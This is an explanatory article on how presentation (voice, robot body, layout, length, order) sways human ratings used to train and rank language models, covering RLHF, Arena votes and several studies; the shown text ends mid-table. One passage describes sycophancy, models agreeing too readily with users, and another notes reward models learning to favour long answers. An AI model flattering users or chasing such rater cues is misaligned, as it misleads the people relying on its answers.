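# Presentation effects that bias human raters in AI preference data

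## How preference data is collected and what a presentation effect is

Preference data records how people judge answers written by AI systems, either by scoring single answers or by choosing between two. Companies and researchers use it to train and rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both uses usually treat a person's judgment as evidence about the content of an answer. But the judgment can also depend on how the answer is presented, such as whether it is spoken or written, or which name it appears under. A presentation effect is a change in judgment that occurs when the presentation changes but the content does not.

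The people who give the verdicts are called raters. Professional raters produce the data behind the most popular models, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Other raters are volunteers who visit a public website, ask two chatbots the same question and say which did better.

### Scores and choices

A rater can score answers one at a time. Lambert's example is a five-point scale on which 1 means incorrect or unhelpful and 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under many chatbot answers are a cruder scale with only two ratings.

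Several later studies use scores from the PRISM dataset. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant typed an opening message on a topic they chose and received up to four answers from different models. They rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The researchers also tried to limit the influence of presentation by instructing the models to stay within 50 words, because length might sway the scores, and by showing every answer whole, since some of the models could not display text piece by piece.

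Kirk and colleagues preferred scores to choices partly because researchers can convert scores into a ranking later, but can't recover scores from a ranking. Slider scores also show how strongly someone prefers an answer. However, they are noisier, because placing an answer on a scale takes more thought than picking a favourite, and two people may give different scores to an answer they like equally.

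Most training data comes from choices, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt (the user's question or request) and says which is better, sometimes with a grade for how much better. An early form at the AI company Anthropic had eight grades, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. An even number of grades has no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. Lambert notes that the developers still reduced each grade to a plain win or loss before training on it.

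Public comparison sites, or arenas, collect choices on a much larger scale. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which opened in 2023 and had gathered more than 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of its rankings. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons because it is hard to hold a large and changing crowd to one grading standard. The French government's arena, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), follows much the same steps.

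There is good evidence that comparisons are steadier over time than absolute verdicts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and, for the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as visitors became harder to please. Among votes that picked one answer, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

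### Turning votes into scores

To rank models from votes, an arena needs one number per model. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which links two scores to the chance that one side wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of A and B, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, each side has a one-half chance of winning. Suppose A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so A should win about 69% of decisive votes. In practice, the votes are known, and the software searches for the scores that make those votes most probable.

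The difference between two scores is called the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If A wins 69 times in 100, its odds are 69 to 31, or about 2.2, and the natural logarithm of 2.2 is about 0.8, the difference we started from. Leaderboards often rescale log-odds to resemble chess ratings. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applies such a scale to French votes. On that scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a difference of 0.8 is about 139 points.

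Log-odds are useful for studying presentation because influences on a vote add up on this scale. Say that bold type is worth 0.3 to an answer. Between two evenly matched answers, it lifts the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. In the example above it lifts A from 69% to 75%. If A already led by 3 points of log-odds, the same bold type would move it only from 95% to 96%. A study that reports percentage points from lopsided pairs can therefore make a cue look weaker than one that reports them from close pairs. (A cue is any feature of presentation that a rater can notice.)

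The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so anything that raises or lowers both by the same amount doesn't affect the predicted vote. If a pleasant voice reads both answers aloud and helps each equally, its effect won't show up in choices between them, but it could show up in scores given to single answers.

### Training on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the same formula to train a model. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model, a second model that gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

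The second step is where raters' habits enter. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, with a small added layer that outputs the score. For every recorded choice, training compares the score of the chosen answer with that of the rejected one and applies a penalty:

penalty = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

where ln is the natural logarithm and P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model puts the chosen answer 0.8 above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.37. If it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the penalty is 1.17. Training changes the reward model's internal settings to bring the average penalty down.

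This calculation is the same whether a rater chose an answer for its accuracy or for its tone. The winning answer isn't necessarily right, since both answers may have been wrong. Any feature of the text that reliably goes with winning can raise the score, which is how reward models have come to give long answers higher scores.

### The same assertions, delivered differently

If raters judge two versions of an answer differently even though both assert the same things, the difference comes from the delivery, so it is a presentation effect.

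Speech changes how an answer is presented without changing its words. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) used a speech synthesiser to turn answers from PRISM into 200 recordings, two for each of 100 prompts. Some raters read the answers and others heard them. Because the words were identical, wording cannot explain a difference between the two sets of ratings. Listeners also rated the sound quality, which helps to separate the effect of speech from the effect of a bad recording. However, the models wrote these answers to be read, and answers written to be heard might be rated differently. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) made a similar comparison on compar:IA, where some visitors watched a text appear gradually on screen and others received the identical text all at once.

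Researchers call the habit of agreeing too readily with the user sycophancy. It is a serious problem in preference data, but it is not a presentation effect, because it changes what an answer claims. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for a comment. An answer that agrees and an answer that corrects the user make opposite claims, so a rater who prefers the first is responding to its content, however flattering the tone. Standardising the voice, layout or speed of the two answers would not reduce the problem.

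Length can reflect both presentation and content. A long answer may repeat itself, or it may include a warning that the short answer left out. Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed 127,092 decisive votes on compar:IA. After they controlled for model, formatting and vocabulary, an answer that was longer by one standard deviation (a typical difference in their data) had 8.3% higher odds of winning. They decline to call this a bias, because a longer answer may also be more complete.

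They also found that length mattered much more among short answers (44.6% higher odds) than among long ones (6.3%). This pattern would be expected if short answers tend to leave out things people want, or if people simply like longer answers but less so as answers grow. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right.

PRISM shows how hard it is to control length in preference data. Despite the instruction to stay within 50 words, the median answer in the sample that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* was 57 words long. Of the features they measured, length had the strongest association with the scores. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. This too is an association, and the longer answers may have scored higher because they contained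 more information.

Researchers can attribute a difference in ratings to presentation when they play or display the same text in two ways. If they instead compare answers that models wrote at different lengths or in different styles, the content may differ too, and even a huge number of votes will not separate its effect from that of presentation. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results and call for experiments that randomly vary the formatting while keeping the content the same.

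### When an effect is a bias

A presentation effect is not always a mistake, because people may reasonably prefer an answer that is easy to follow. Similarly, a company that makes a voice assistant wants to know whether customers like the voice. Lambert argues that style is part of what RLHF offers users, since a text's style and content are closely connected.

Whether a presentation effect is a bias depends on what the data is for. In their study of compar:IA, Chen and colleagues explain this distinction using leaderboards. If a leaderboard is meant to measure the quality of the text a model writes, delivery is a confound, a second influence mixed in with the one being measured. A model whose answers were presented less appealingly would rank lower for reasons unrelated to its writing. If the leaderboard is meant to measure the service a person experiences, delivery belongs in the score.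 Even then, a vote can fail to reflect part of the experience. For example, a delay that slows both answers makes the user wait but doesn't change which answer wins.

Votes on a whole service are a fair guide to which service people like, but they can mislead when used to train a reward model that takes only text as input. Such a model has no information about the voice or delay that influenced a vote. The influence therefore adds noise or, if the better delivery tended to accompany a certain kind of text, makes that kind of text seem better than it is.

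Whether a presentation effect is an error also depends on what the rater is asked. A rater who says they enjoyed the spoken answer more than its transcript is reporting a preference, which no outside fact can contradict. If they say it contains fewer factual errors than the transcript, they have made a mistake, whether the data is for ranking texts or improving a product. Experiments that ask separately about accuracy, trust and enjoyment are therefore more informative than those that record only an overall preference.

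### How delivery can change a judgment of content

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model helps explain why a rater who means to judge accuracy might be swayed by an answer's voice or layout. In this model, a judge cannot see the quality in question directly and infers it from visible cues. Few raters will check every claim in an answer, so they rely on cues such as its length, fluency or apparent confidence. Some cues are more reliable than others, and raters go wrong when they give a cue more weight than its connection with the quality justifies.

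After each conversation in PRISM, participants rated the opening answer they had liked best on several qualities, including how factual and informative it was. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with features of the text. Participants tended to rate the favoured answer as more factual when it was longer than its rivals, by 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra length. The association was only 0.01 for a rough measure of how many figures and names the answer contained per hundred words. Both numbers are small, and neither shows that longer answers were less accurate than participants thought. But they suggest that people judge how factual an answer is partly by features other than the density of facts.

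The halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920, occurs when a rater's overall impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. Raters who like an answer overall mark it up on those qualities, and raters who dislike it mark it down, even on qualities that have little to do with why they dislike it. A confident tone should mainly raise ratings of accuracy if raters treat it as a sign of knowledge, but it should also raise ratings of unrelated qualities if it simply makes raters like the answer.

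Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found what looks like a halo effect. They asked paid raters to mark specific errors in answers from language models and, as an attention check, included answers that the same models had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant. They also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt and the instructions told raters to judge factuality in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly decided the answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it. A simpler explanation is also possible, at least for factuality. A rater who has just read a question about one thing may see a true statement about another as a wrong answer.

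## One language model as text, voice and robot

Embodiment means giving an AI system a physical or animated body through which it speaks and acts. A body gives raters cues that plain text lacks, such as a face, gestures and a sense of company. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) studied how people respond to the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, as a text chat, a voice and a robot.

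The robot was Pepper, a humanoid that gestures while it talks. For the voice version, the researchers hid the same Pepper behind a screen. Each of the 32 participants used all three versions, in an order that varied from person to person, and did one of four tasks with them: learning to make a café drink from the system's instructions, haggling with it over the price of a second-hand item, discussing what to pack for a trip, or taking turns with it to add sentences to a story. The topic changed slightly between versions (a ski trip, then a beach trip, for instance) so that practice on one would not carry over to the next.

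### Ratings and interviews

After using each version, participants rated the system's intelligence, likeability, human-likeness and liveliness on five-point scales, and their own satisfaction on a seven-point scale. Kim and colleagues also measured how much each person typed or said, and counted failures, including interruptions, misheard speech and nonsensical answers.

Satisfaction was the only rating that differed significantly between the versions (p = .028, where p is the probability of differences at least this large if the version had no effect). People were more satisfied with text than with the voice, and marginally more than with the robot. Perceived intelligence and likeability did not differ significantly.

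This is weak evidence that the body had no effect on those two ratings. When 32 people each rate two versions, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, measured on the gaps between each person's two ratings. A smaller effect would probably have gone unnoticed, but it could still matter in a large set of preference data.

The interviews suggest that a physical body helped with some tasks and hindered others. People who made drinks or haggled tended to favour the robot. Six of the drink-makers preferred it, partly because they could ask questions while their hands were busy, and four said its social cues made them more receptive to its instructions. Four of the hagglers said it was the best of the three versions at building the rapport a negotiation needs. One was content to use the text chat to discuss a coffee machine, but not to discuss a car.

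People who packed for a trip or wrote a story tended to prefer text. Four of the story-writers felt uncomfortable when the robot looked at them while they tried to think. One admitted saying "more random stuff" because they felt they had to reply at once. The quality of the conversation also raised people's expectations of the robot's body. A participant who admired the way Pepper talked found its unrelated arm movements "kind of creepy" by comparison.

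If a robot body raises ratings in one task and lowers them in another, the average across tasks can be close to zero. The study had only about eight people on each task, too few to look for such a pattern in the scores.

### Why the design cannot isolate a rating bias

A test of delivery alone needs the same answers in text, voice and robot form, but GPT-3.5 wrote each answer during the conversation, at a setting where its wording can vary even when the question is the same.

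Participants also typed significantly longer inputs than they spoke, especially when writing stories. Several found it hard to voice creative ideas on the spot, whereas typing let them organise their thoughts. The story-writer who felt hurried by the robot's gaze also gave the model a poorer prompt. A model can write a more fitting reply to a fuller prompt, so better answers may explain some of the text version's higher satisfaction.

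The text chat received exactly what people typed, while the voice and robot versions received a transcript from Google's speech-to-text service, which made some errors. The voice and robot versions also interrupted people who had paused. Failures were most common with the voice, less common with the robot and rarest with text, and Kim and colleagues attribute the differences in satisfaction to these failures. Speech recognition did not cause every bad answer. One participant recalled Pepper suggesting a baking tray as something to ski on, and said that they felt less connection with it afterwards. Someone reading the transcript would presumably also rate that answer poorly.

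Comparing the visible robot with the hidden one avoids differences in voice and speech recognition, but the conversations still differed. People could see Pepper lower its arms or tilt its head when it finished speaking, and without those signals they often could not tell when to talk. The visible body therefore made the conversation run better. A higher rating for the visible robot could reflect that improvement, a more generous judgment of the same words, or both. Anyone training a text model on the ratings would need to know which.

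People may also give an embodied system different information than they give a text system. In *Talking Surveys* (2025), respondents answered questions either by speaking to a photorealistic animated interviewer or by typing to a text agent. The spoken replies conveyed more information but were slightly less clear and less relevant. A chatbot that had to respond to those replies would therefore have received different input in the two conditions.

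### Studies with newer models

Some later experiments found a small advantage for a body, some found a small advantage for a voice alone, and others found no difference. Most of them also changed something besides the body.

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a voice alone with a virtual human, an animated person on a screen. Ten psychology practitioners played a distressed first-year student and talked to each version for a few minutes. On scales from 0 to 10, the voice alone scored higher than the virtual human for the quality of the conversation (7.5 against 7.0), trust (7.5 against 7.05) and how well it addressed the student's concerns (8.15 against 7.2).

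The researchers did not test any of these differences for significance. The gap in quality is about 0.3 standard deviations, which could easily arise by chance with ten people. Each practitioner tried a general-purpose system and one designed around cognitive behavioural therapy. The software also differed, because the general-purpose system ran in ChatGPT's own voice mode when it had no face and through another company's product when it had one. One practitioner found the face friendly and easy to talk to, while another said that hearing only a voice let them imagine someone they trusted.

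*Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment and tests its results for statistical significance. Sixty people talked about a fictional young woman in need, either with the robot Pepper or with a chatbot that spoke through a laptop. Both used GPT-4o, instructed to sound either empathetic or neutral, which made four groups of 15. Participants then said how many hours they would volunteer to help her. The two robot groups together averaged 3.7 hours and the two chatbot groups 3.8. Neither the hours nor the ratings of likeability, trust and social presence differed significantly among the four groups.

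The reported degrees of freedom don't match the sample size. They are given as 3 and 26, which would fit 30 people in four groups, but 60 people should give 3 and 56. This may be a misprint. Even with all 60 people, a comparison of 30 robot users with 30 chatbot users would probably miss any difference much smaller than three-quarters of a standard deviation. The result rules out a dramatic effect of the robot's body in this setting, but not a modest one.

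In *Botson* (2026), participants gave GPT-4o an average of 4.33 for helpfulness when it was only a voice and 2.83 when it spoke through a low-cost robot. They also said the voice-only version sounded more natural, so the robot's poorer voice may explain the gap. When asked which version they trusted more to give correct answers, participants were exactly neutral on average. They seem to have judged the quality of the conversation separately from the reliability of the answers, a distinction that a single overall score would have hidden.

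*How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024) comes closer to a fair test of whether a physical body affects ratings. It compared Nao, a small humanoid robot, with a virtual human called Jack. Both used ChatGPT, and the researchers describe their delivery as nearly identical. Participants liked Nao more and thought it more intelligent. Some said they preferred Nao because its recommendations were specific. ChatGPT wrote each reply afresh, so Nao's advice may really have been more specific. Or participants may have found similar advice more specific when a robot gave it, which would be a presentation effect.

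In *Future You* (2025), people talked to a simulation of their own future self, built on Claude 4. Different groups used the same system as text, a voice or an animated avatar, but their ratings of the interaction hardly varied. Its designers attribute this to the personal details the system used in every format, which they say mattered more than its appearance.

Typed input is an easy way to stop speech recognition from making answers unequal. In *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026), students typed their messages whether they used a robot or a chatbot. The robot read each GPT-3.5 reply aloud before it appeared on screen. Over 15 days, psychological distress fell significantly among students who used the robot and among those who used ordinary worksheets, but not among those who used the chatbot. However,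 only 38 students took part across the three groups, and a significant fall in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differed. The study also measured how the students felt, which can improve for many reasons besides the quality of the answers.

### A robot in the room or on a screen

Since at least 2004, robotics researchers have studied whether people respond differently to a robot in the room than to the same robot, or an animated version of it, on a screen. Most of this work predates chatbots like ChatGPT. In several experiments, the robot gave set instructions or asked set questions, so its words varied less than a language model's do in open conversation.

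*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments and recorded the direction of each result but not its size. Robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on a screen, and people viewed them more positively and performed better with them. People responded no differently to a real robot shown on a screen than to an animated character. Li concluded that physical presence matters, rather than having a physical body. A 2008 experiment described in the survey *Appearance* (2021) suggests that the body matters slightly too. Responses were generally most favourable to a robot in the room, followed by a life-size video of it, a life-size animation, and an animation on a computer monitor.

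Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) counted results from 65 studies in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*. For people's perceptions of the robot, 43 results favoured a physical body, 7 went against it and 7 were neutral. For task performance, the counts were 37, 3 and 12. These counts suggest that a body usually helps, but they weight small and large studies equally and do not measure how much a body helps.

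In *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* (2022), Liang and Nejat combined 14 studies of human–robot interaction (HRI) with robots that assist people. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The overall advantage of a robot in the room over a remote one was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.15). It was 0.65 (0.10 to 1.20) for perceptions and attitudes, which include liking, trust and helpfulness, and 0.80 (0.37 to 1.24) for what they call efficacy. The efficacy category mixes task performance with compliance and social presence, so there is no separate figure for persuasion. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and Liang and Nejat considered publication bias a serious concern.

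Some of the experiments deal more directly with how people judge what a machine tells them. In one, 60 students answered questions, heard Nao's feedback and could then change their answers. They changed them more often when Nao was in the room, and found it more credible. In another, 100 people solved puzzles with advice from a small robot called Keepon. Those who had the robot beside them solved the puzzles faster but did not rate the advice as significantly more relevant or easier to understand, so physical presence can apparently affect how people use advice without affecting how they rate it.

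Liang and Nejat classify only one of the 14 studies as question answering, the activity most like what a chatbot does. In that study, 18 high-school students asked the robot Pepper common questions, in person or over a video call. They found the robot more sociable and more human-like in person, but not significantly more intelligent or trustworthy.

A newer meta-analysis, *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the older one. It included only studies that compared the same type of robot in person and on a screen or in virtual reality, and found no significant effect on human-likeness (a correlation of −0.01), social presence (−0.12) or engagement (−0.19). It did not pool results for liking, persuasion or the quality of answers.

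The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A Hedges' g of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. Negative values probably mean that the robot in the room did better. If so, the confidence intervals for social presence (−0.41 to 0.16) and engagement (−0.42 to 0.04) include an effect of that size, and only the interval for human-likeness excludes it. Esterwood and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, in which physical robots had an advantage on objective measures, such as behaviour, but not on subjective ones, such as questionnaires. Preference data consists of subjective judgments, so the strongest evidence for physical presence may not apply to it.

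A robot's physical presence can also coincide with lower ratings. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares people who handled real wires under a robot's spoken guidance with participants in an earlier online study of the same system. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly (4.60 in person, 4.21 online), but the score for trust and competence was lower in person (4.87, against 5.74 online). The participants and the demands of the task also differed, so the robot's presence may not be the cause.

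### An experiment with fixed answers

No published experiment appears to have played the same recorded answers from a language model through different bodies and asked people to rate them. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would collect a model's answers to a set of questions, plant factual errors in some, and record them all in one synthetic voice. Raters would press a button to hear each answer, so the experiment would not need speech recognition and raters could not influence the model.

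Some answers would come from a robot in view and others from the same robot behind a screen, as in Kim and colleagues' voice condition. This would keep the loudspeaker and motor noise the same. A video of the robot with the same soundtrack would separate the effect of its presence in the room from the effect of seeing it. Each rater would hear a given answer only once, and the researchers would rotate the answers so that each was presented in every condition. Raters would score accuracy, helpfulness and liking separately. The planted errors would show whether a body makes people less likely to notice mistakes. The experiment would need about 200 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two conditions.

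The researchers could also ask raters to choose between two answers, but each pair would need one answer from the visible robot and one from the hidden robot, because a benefit shared by both answers cancels out. Half the raters should hear answer A from the visible robot and answer B from the hidden one, and the other half the reverse. If the answers were well matched and the visible robot won 55% of decisive votes, seeing the robot would add about 0.2 to the log-odds that an answer wins.

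Recordings cannot capture how a body improves or disrupts a live conversation. To study that effect, researchers could keep transcripts of live sessions and ask new raters to read them without knowing which version of the system gave the answers. If the original users preferred the robot but the new raters scored its answers no higher than the chatbot's, better wording would probably not explain the users' preference.

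## The same answers read and heard

Answers are easier to hold fixed in studies of speech than in studies of robots, because a synthesiser can read any text aloud word for word. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Aaron Broukhim, Nadir Weibel and Eshin Jolly had PRISM answers read aloud this way. Their results matter to developers of voice assistants, who often rely on preferences people formed while reading.

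The researchers picked 100 prompts at random, but drew 25 of them from the prompts whose two answers differed most in length, by at least 449 characters. One female synthetic voice, chosen because it sounded clear and neutral, read every answer.

Half of the 106 people recruited in the United States read the answers, and half heard them. Twelve failed an attention check, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each person judged 20 prompts, so each answer received about nine ratings in each medium.

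All raters read the prompt and any earlier conversation on screen, then received the two answers one after the other. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could replay it. Raters scored both answers on PRISM's 100-point slider, then chose one or declared a tie. Listeners spent 136 seconds on each prompt and readers spent 79, but the two groups found the task equally difficult.

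### What changed when people listened

The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each answer to find that group's winner for each prompt. Readers and listeners had the same winner for 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as if one group had picked between the two answers at random.

Listeners also expressed preferences based on smaller differences between answers. When readers preferred one answer, they had scored the two an average of 41.7 points apart, compared with 27.9 for listeners. Listeners used less of the scale, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. In a later analysis of 30 prompts, the researchers divided each gap by the spread of that rater's own scores, and the readers' gaps were still larger.

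The difference matters when developers convert scores into choices. If they treated any gap under 25 points as a tie, they would discard more than half of listeners' declared preferences, which had a median gap of 20 points, but fewer than half of readers', which had a median of 34.

Longer answers scored higher in both media, but length helped less in audio. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 4.92 more points from readers and 3.52 more from listeners, though the evidence for a difference between the media is weak (p = .045). Broukhim and colleagues suggest that the effect may be smaller in audio because listeners cannot see at a glance how long an answer is.

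The second answer scored 2.61 points higher than the first, and the advantage was similar for readers and listeners. It therefore seems to come from judging answers in sequence rather than from hearing them. The researchers varied the order between raters, so the advantage did not favor either answer in the averages. If every rater had received the answers in the same order, adding more raters would not have removed it.

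Listeners also scored answers about 6 points higher than readers did, but this difference would cancel out when raters choose between two spoken answers.

The recordings may also have influenced the scores. When listeners rated the sound of an answer one standard deviation higher, they rated its content 7.8 points higher, even though the same voice read every answer. Better recordings may have made the content seem better, or listeners may have rated the sound higher because they liked the answer, a halo effect.

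### How many raters are enough

Individual ratings were noisy in both media. Broukhim and colleagues measured the noise with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when raters score the same answers with perfect consistency and close to 0 when their scores are barely related. The ICC for a single rater was 0.312 in audio and 0.241 in text. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning, explains that a single-rater ICC is roughly the correlation to expect between two people's scores. The ICC of an average is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of raters.

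Averaging helps because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. If the ICC of one rater is r, the ICC of an average over k raters is:

ICC of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Audio answers had 9.2 ratings each on average. The numerator is therefore 9.2 × 0.312, or 2.87, and the denominator is 1 + 8.2 × 0.312, or 3.56, which gives 0.806. The same formula gives 0.738 for text answers, which had 8.9 ratings each on average.

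By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. The reliability of three raters would be moderate in audio (0.58) and just below moderate in text (0.49). Reaching 0.75 would take seven listeners or ten readers.

These numbers do not apply to other tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers from language models, and their averaged ratings had an ICC of 0.996, so a single rater would have been nearly as good as all nine.

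At the other extreme, individual readers who chose between AI-written stories in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) hardly agreed at all. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), ten linguists rated machine-written sentences in Kanuri, a language of West and Central Africa. Five or six linguists were enough to reach 0.5 for sentences from two Claude models, but all ten were too few for sentences from two OpenAI models.

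Agreement depends on the answers being rated as well as on the raters. If all the answers are about equally good, even careful raters will have a low ICC, because there is little real difference for them to agree about.

### Did readers and listeners really prefer different answers?

The 53% figure needs to be compared with how often two groups of readers, or two groups of listeners, would agree with each other. An average of nine ratings is still noisy, so even two groups with identical tastes would disagree about some winners. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that preferences formed by reading are useless for speech.

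In an appendix to *Same Words, Different Judgments*, the researchers repeatedly split the readers into two random halves for 30 of the prompts and compared the halves' winning responses. The halves agreed 54% of the time on average, and halves of the listener group agreed 56% of the time. So readers agreed with each other on these prompts about as often as they agreed with listeners on the full set.

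This benchmark is too low for the full experiment, partly because each half had only four or five ratings per answer. Extrapolating to groups of nine raises the expected agreement to about 59%. Ratings of these 30 prompts were also unusually inconsistent, with ICCs for the group averages of only 0.450 in text and 0.657 in audio.

The ICCs for all 100 prompts give a higher estimate. If preferences and noise both follow a bell curve, and if choosing a winner is as reliable as rating an answer, then two groups with the same tastes should agree on about 78% of prompts. This is probably too high, because the same calculation for the half-groups predicts agreement of 60% in text and 66% in audio, well above what the researchers observed. One possible reason is that raters agree that both answers to one prompt are better than both answers to another, which raises the ICC but does not help to pick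 a winner.

The right benchmark therefore probably lies between 59% and 78%. With only 100 prompts, the observed 53% is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 43% to 63%, so noise could explain the result if the benchmark is near 59%, but not if it is closer to 78%. The researchers have released their data, so anyone could narrow the benchmark's range by splitting the groups in the same way on all 100 prompts.

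A separate test gives better evidence that the medium mattered. For each rater and prompt, the researchers subtracted one answer's score from the other's. They then fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences between raters and between prompts. The model fitted significantly better when the effect of the medium could vary from prompt to prompt (p < .001). These effects had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so on roughly a third of prompts, hearing the answers instead of reading them would move the gap between their scores by more than 13 points in either direction.

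A shift of that size can reverse the result of a close comparison but not a lopsided one. This fits the study's finding that readers and listeners agreed more often on prompts where both groups had a clear favourite.

Readers and listeners disagreed most over the request "Talk about an interesting fact about fishes." One answer gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the answer with three facts, by 82.2 points to 47.8, while listeners preferred the answer with one, by 90.7 to 58.2. One listener complained that the longer answer strayed from the request, since the user had asked for a single fact. By a rough calculation, the total swing of 67 points is about five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though this was the most extreme of 100 prompts.

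In another case, one answer recommended a film and then added invented dialogue. Readers scored this answer about the same as the other one (68.4 against 66.4), and one reader dismissed the dialogue as "extra junk". Listeners gave it 33.7 and the other answer 75.2, perhaps because they could not skip the dialogue.

Listening can also make a fault less noticeable. One prompt asked for a six-month story about professional wrestling. Readers marked down an answer that broke off partway through, but listeners preferred it, and one said it told "a much better story". Checking whether a plot covers six months is harder when the answer is 72 seconds of speech.

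It is hard to predict which prompts will behave this way. The length difference between the two answers explained only about 5% of the variation in the medium's effect, and adding the type of request did not significantly improve the prediction.

### Answers that suit the page better than the ear

An earlier experiment helps explain why people might prefer different answers when they listen than when they read. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 80 questions that someone might ask a voice assistant. They collected ratings of the same answers as text and as synthetic speech, on scales from 0 to 2.

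| Quality | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the last three differences are significant. Most of the low scores for length and information came from people who found the answers too long or thought they gave too much information. Scores for helpfulness and correctness were so close to the maximum that the scale could hardly have shown an advantage for either medium.

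These listeners disliked long answers, but those in *Same Words, Different Judgments* gave longer answers slightly higher scores. The results may be compatible. PRISM's 50-word limit corresponds to about 20 seconds of speech in the later study, and more detail may improve an answer of that length but make a much longer one tedious. Cho and colleagues also asked about length directly, and people can find an answer too long but still prefer it to a shorter one that says less.

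Cho and colleagues then collected 20,000 comparisons from people who could only listen to the answers, and used these to train two small language models, OLMo and Falcon. When they combined this training with instructions and examples of good spoken answers, listeners preferred the new answers to the original models' or called a tie in about three-quarters of comparisons. OLMo's answers shrank from an average of 211 words to 96, but Falcon's grew from 45 to 51, so making answers suitable for speech is not just a matter of shortening them. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has since used the same comparisons to train Japanese models.

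### Other voices and a spoken conversation

One female voice cannot represent speech in general, so Broukhim and colleagues repeated their experiment on 30 prompts with three other voices. One was a male voice from the same synthesiser as the original. The second came from a system called Chatterbox and was the most expressive, with almost twice the original voice's variation in pitch. The third was a higher-pitched female voice called Serena. Between 15 and 17 people heard each voice.

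In a second follow-up, on a partly different set of 30 prompts, people heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it. One voice spoke both the user's and the chatbot's lines for 22 listeners, while another 23 heard a different voice for each. The table gives the average gap between two answers when a rater preferred one, with the results for text and the original voice recalculated on the same prompts.

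| Prompts | What raters received | Average gap (points) | Single-rater ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Text | 41.4 | 0.147 |
| First set | Original voice | 29.3 | 0.285 |
| First set | Male voice | 28.1 | 0.226 |
| First set | Expressive voice (Chatterbox) | 36.7 | 0.266 |
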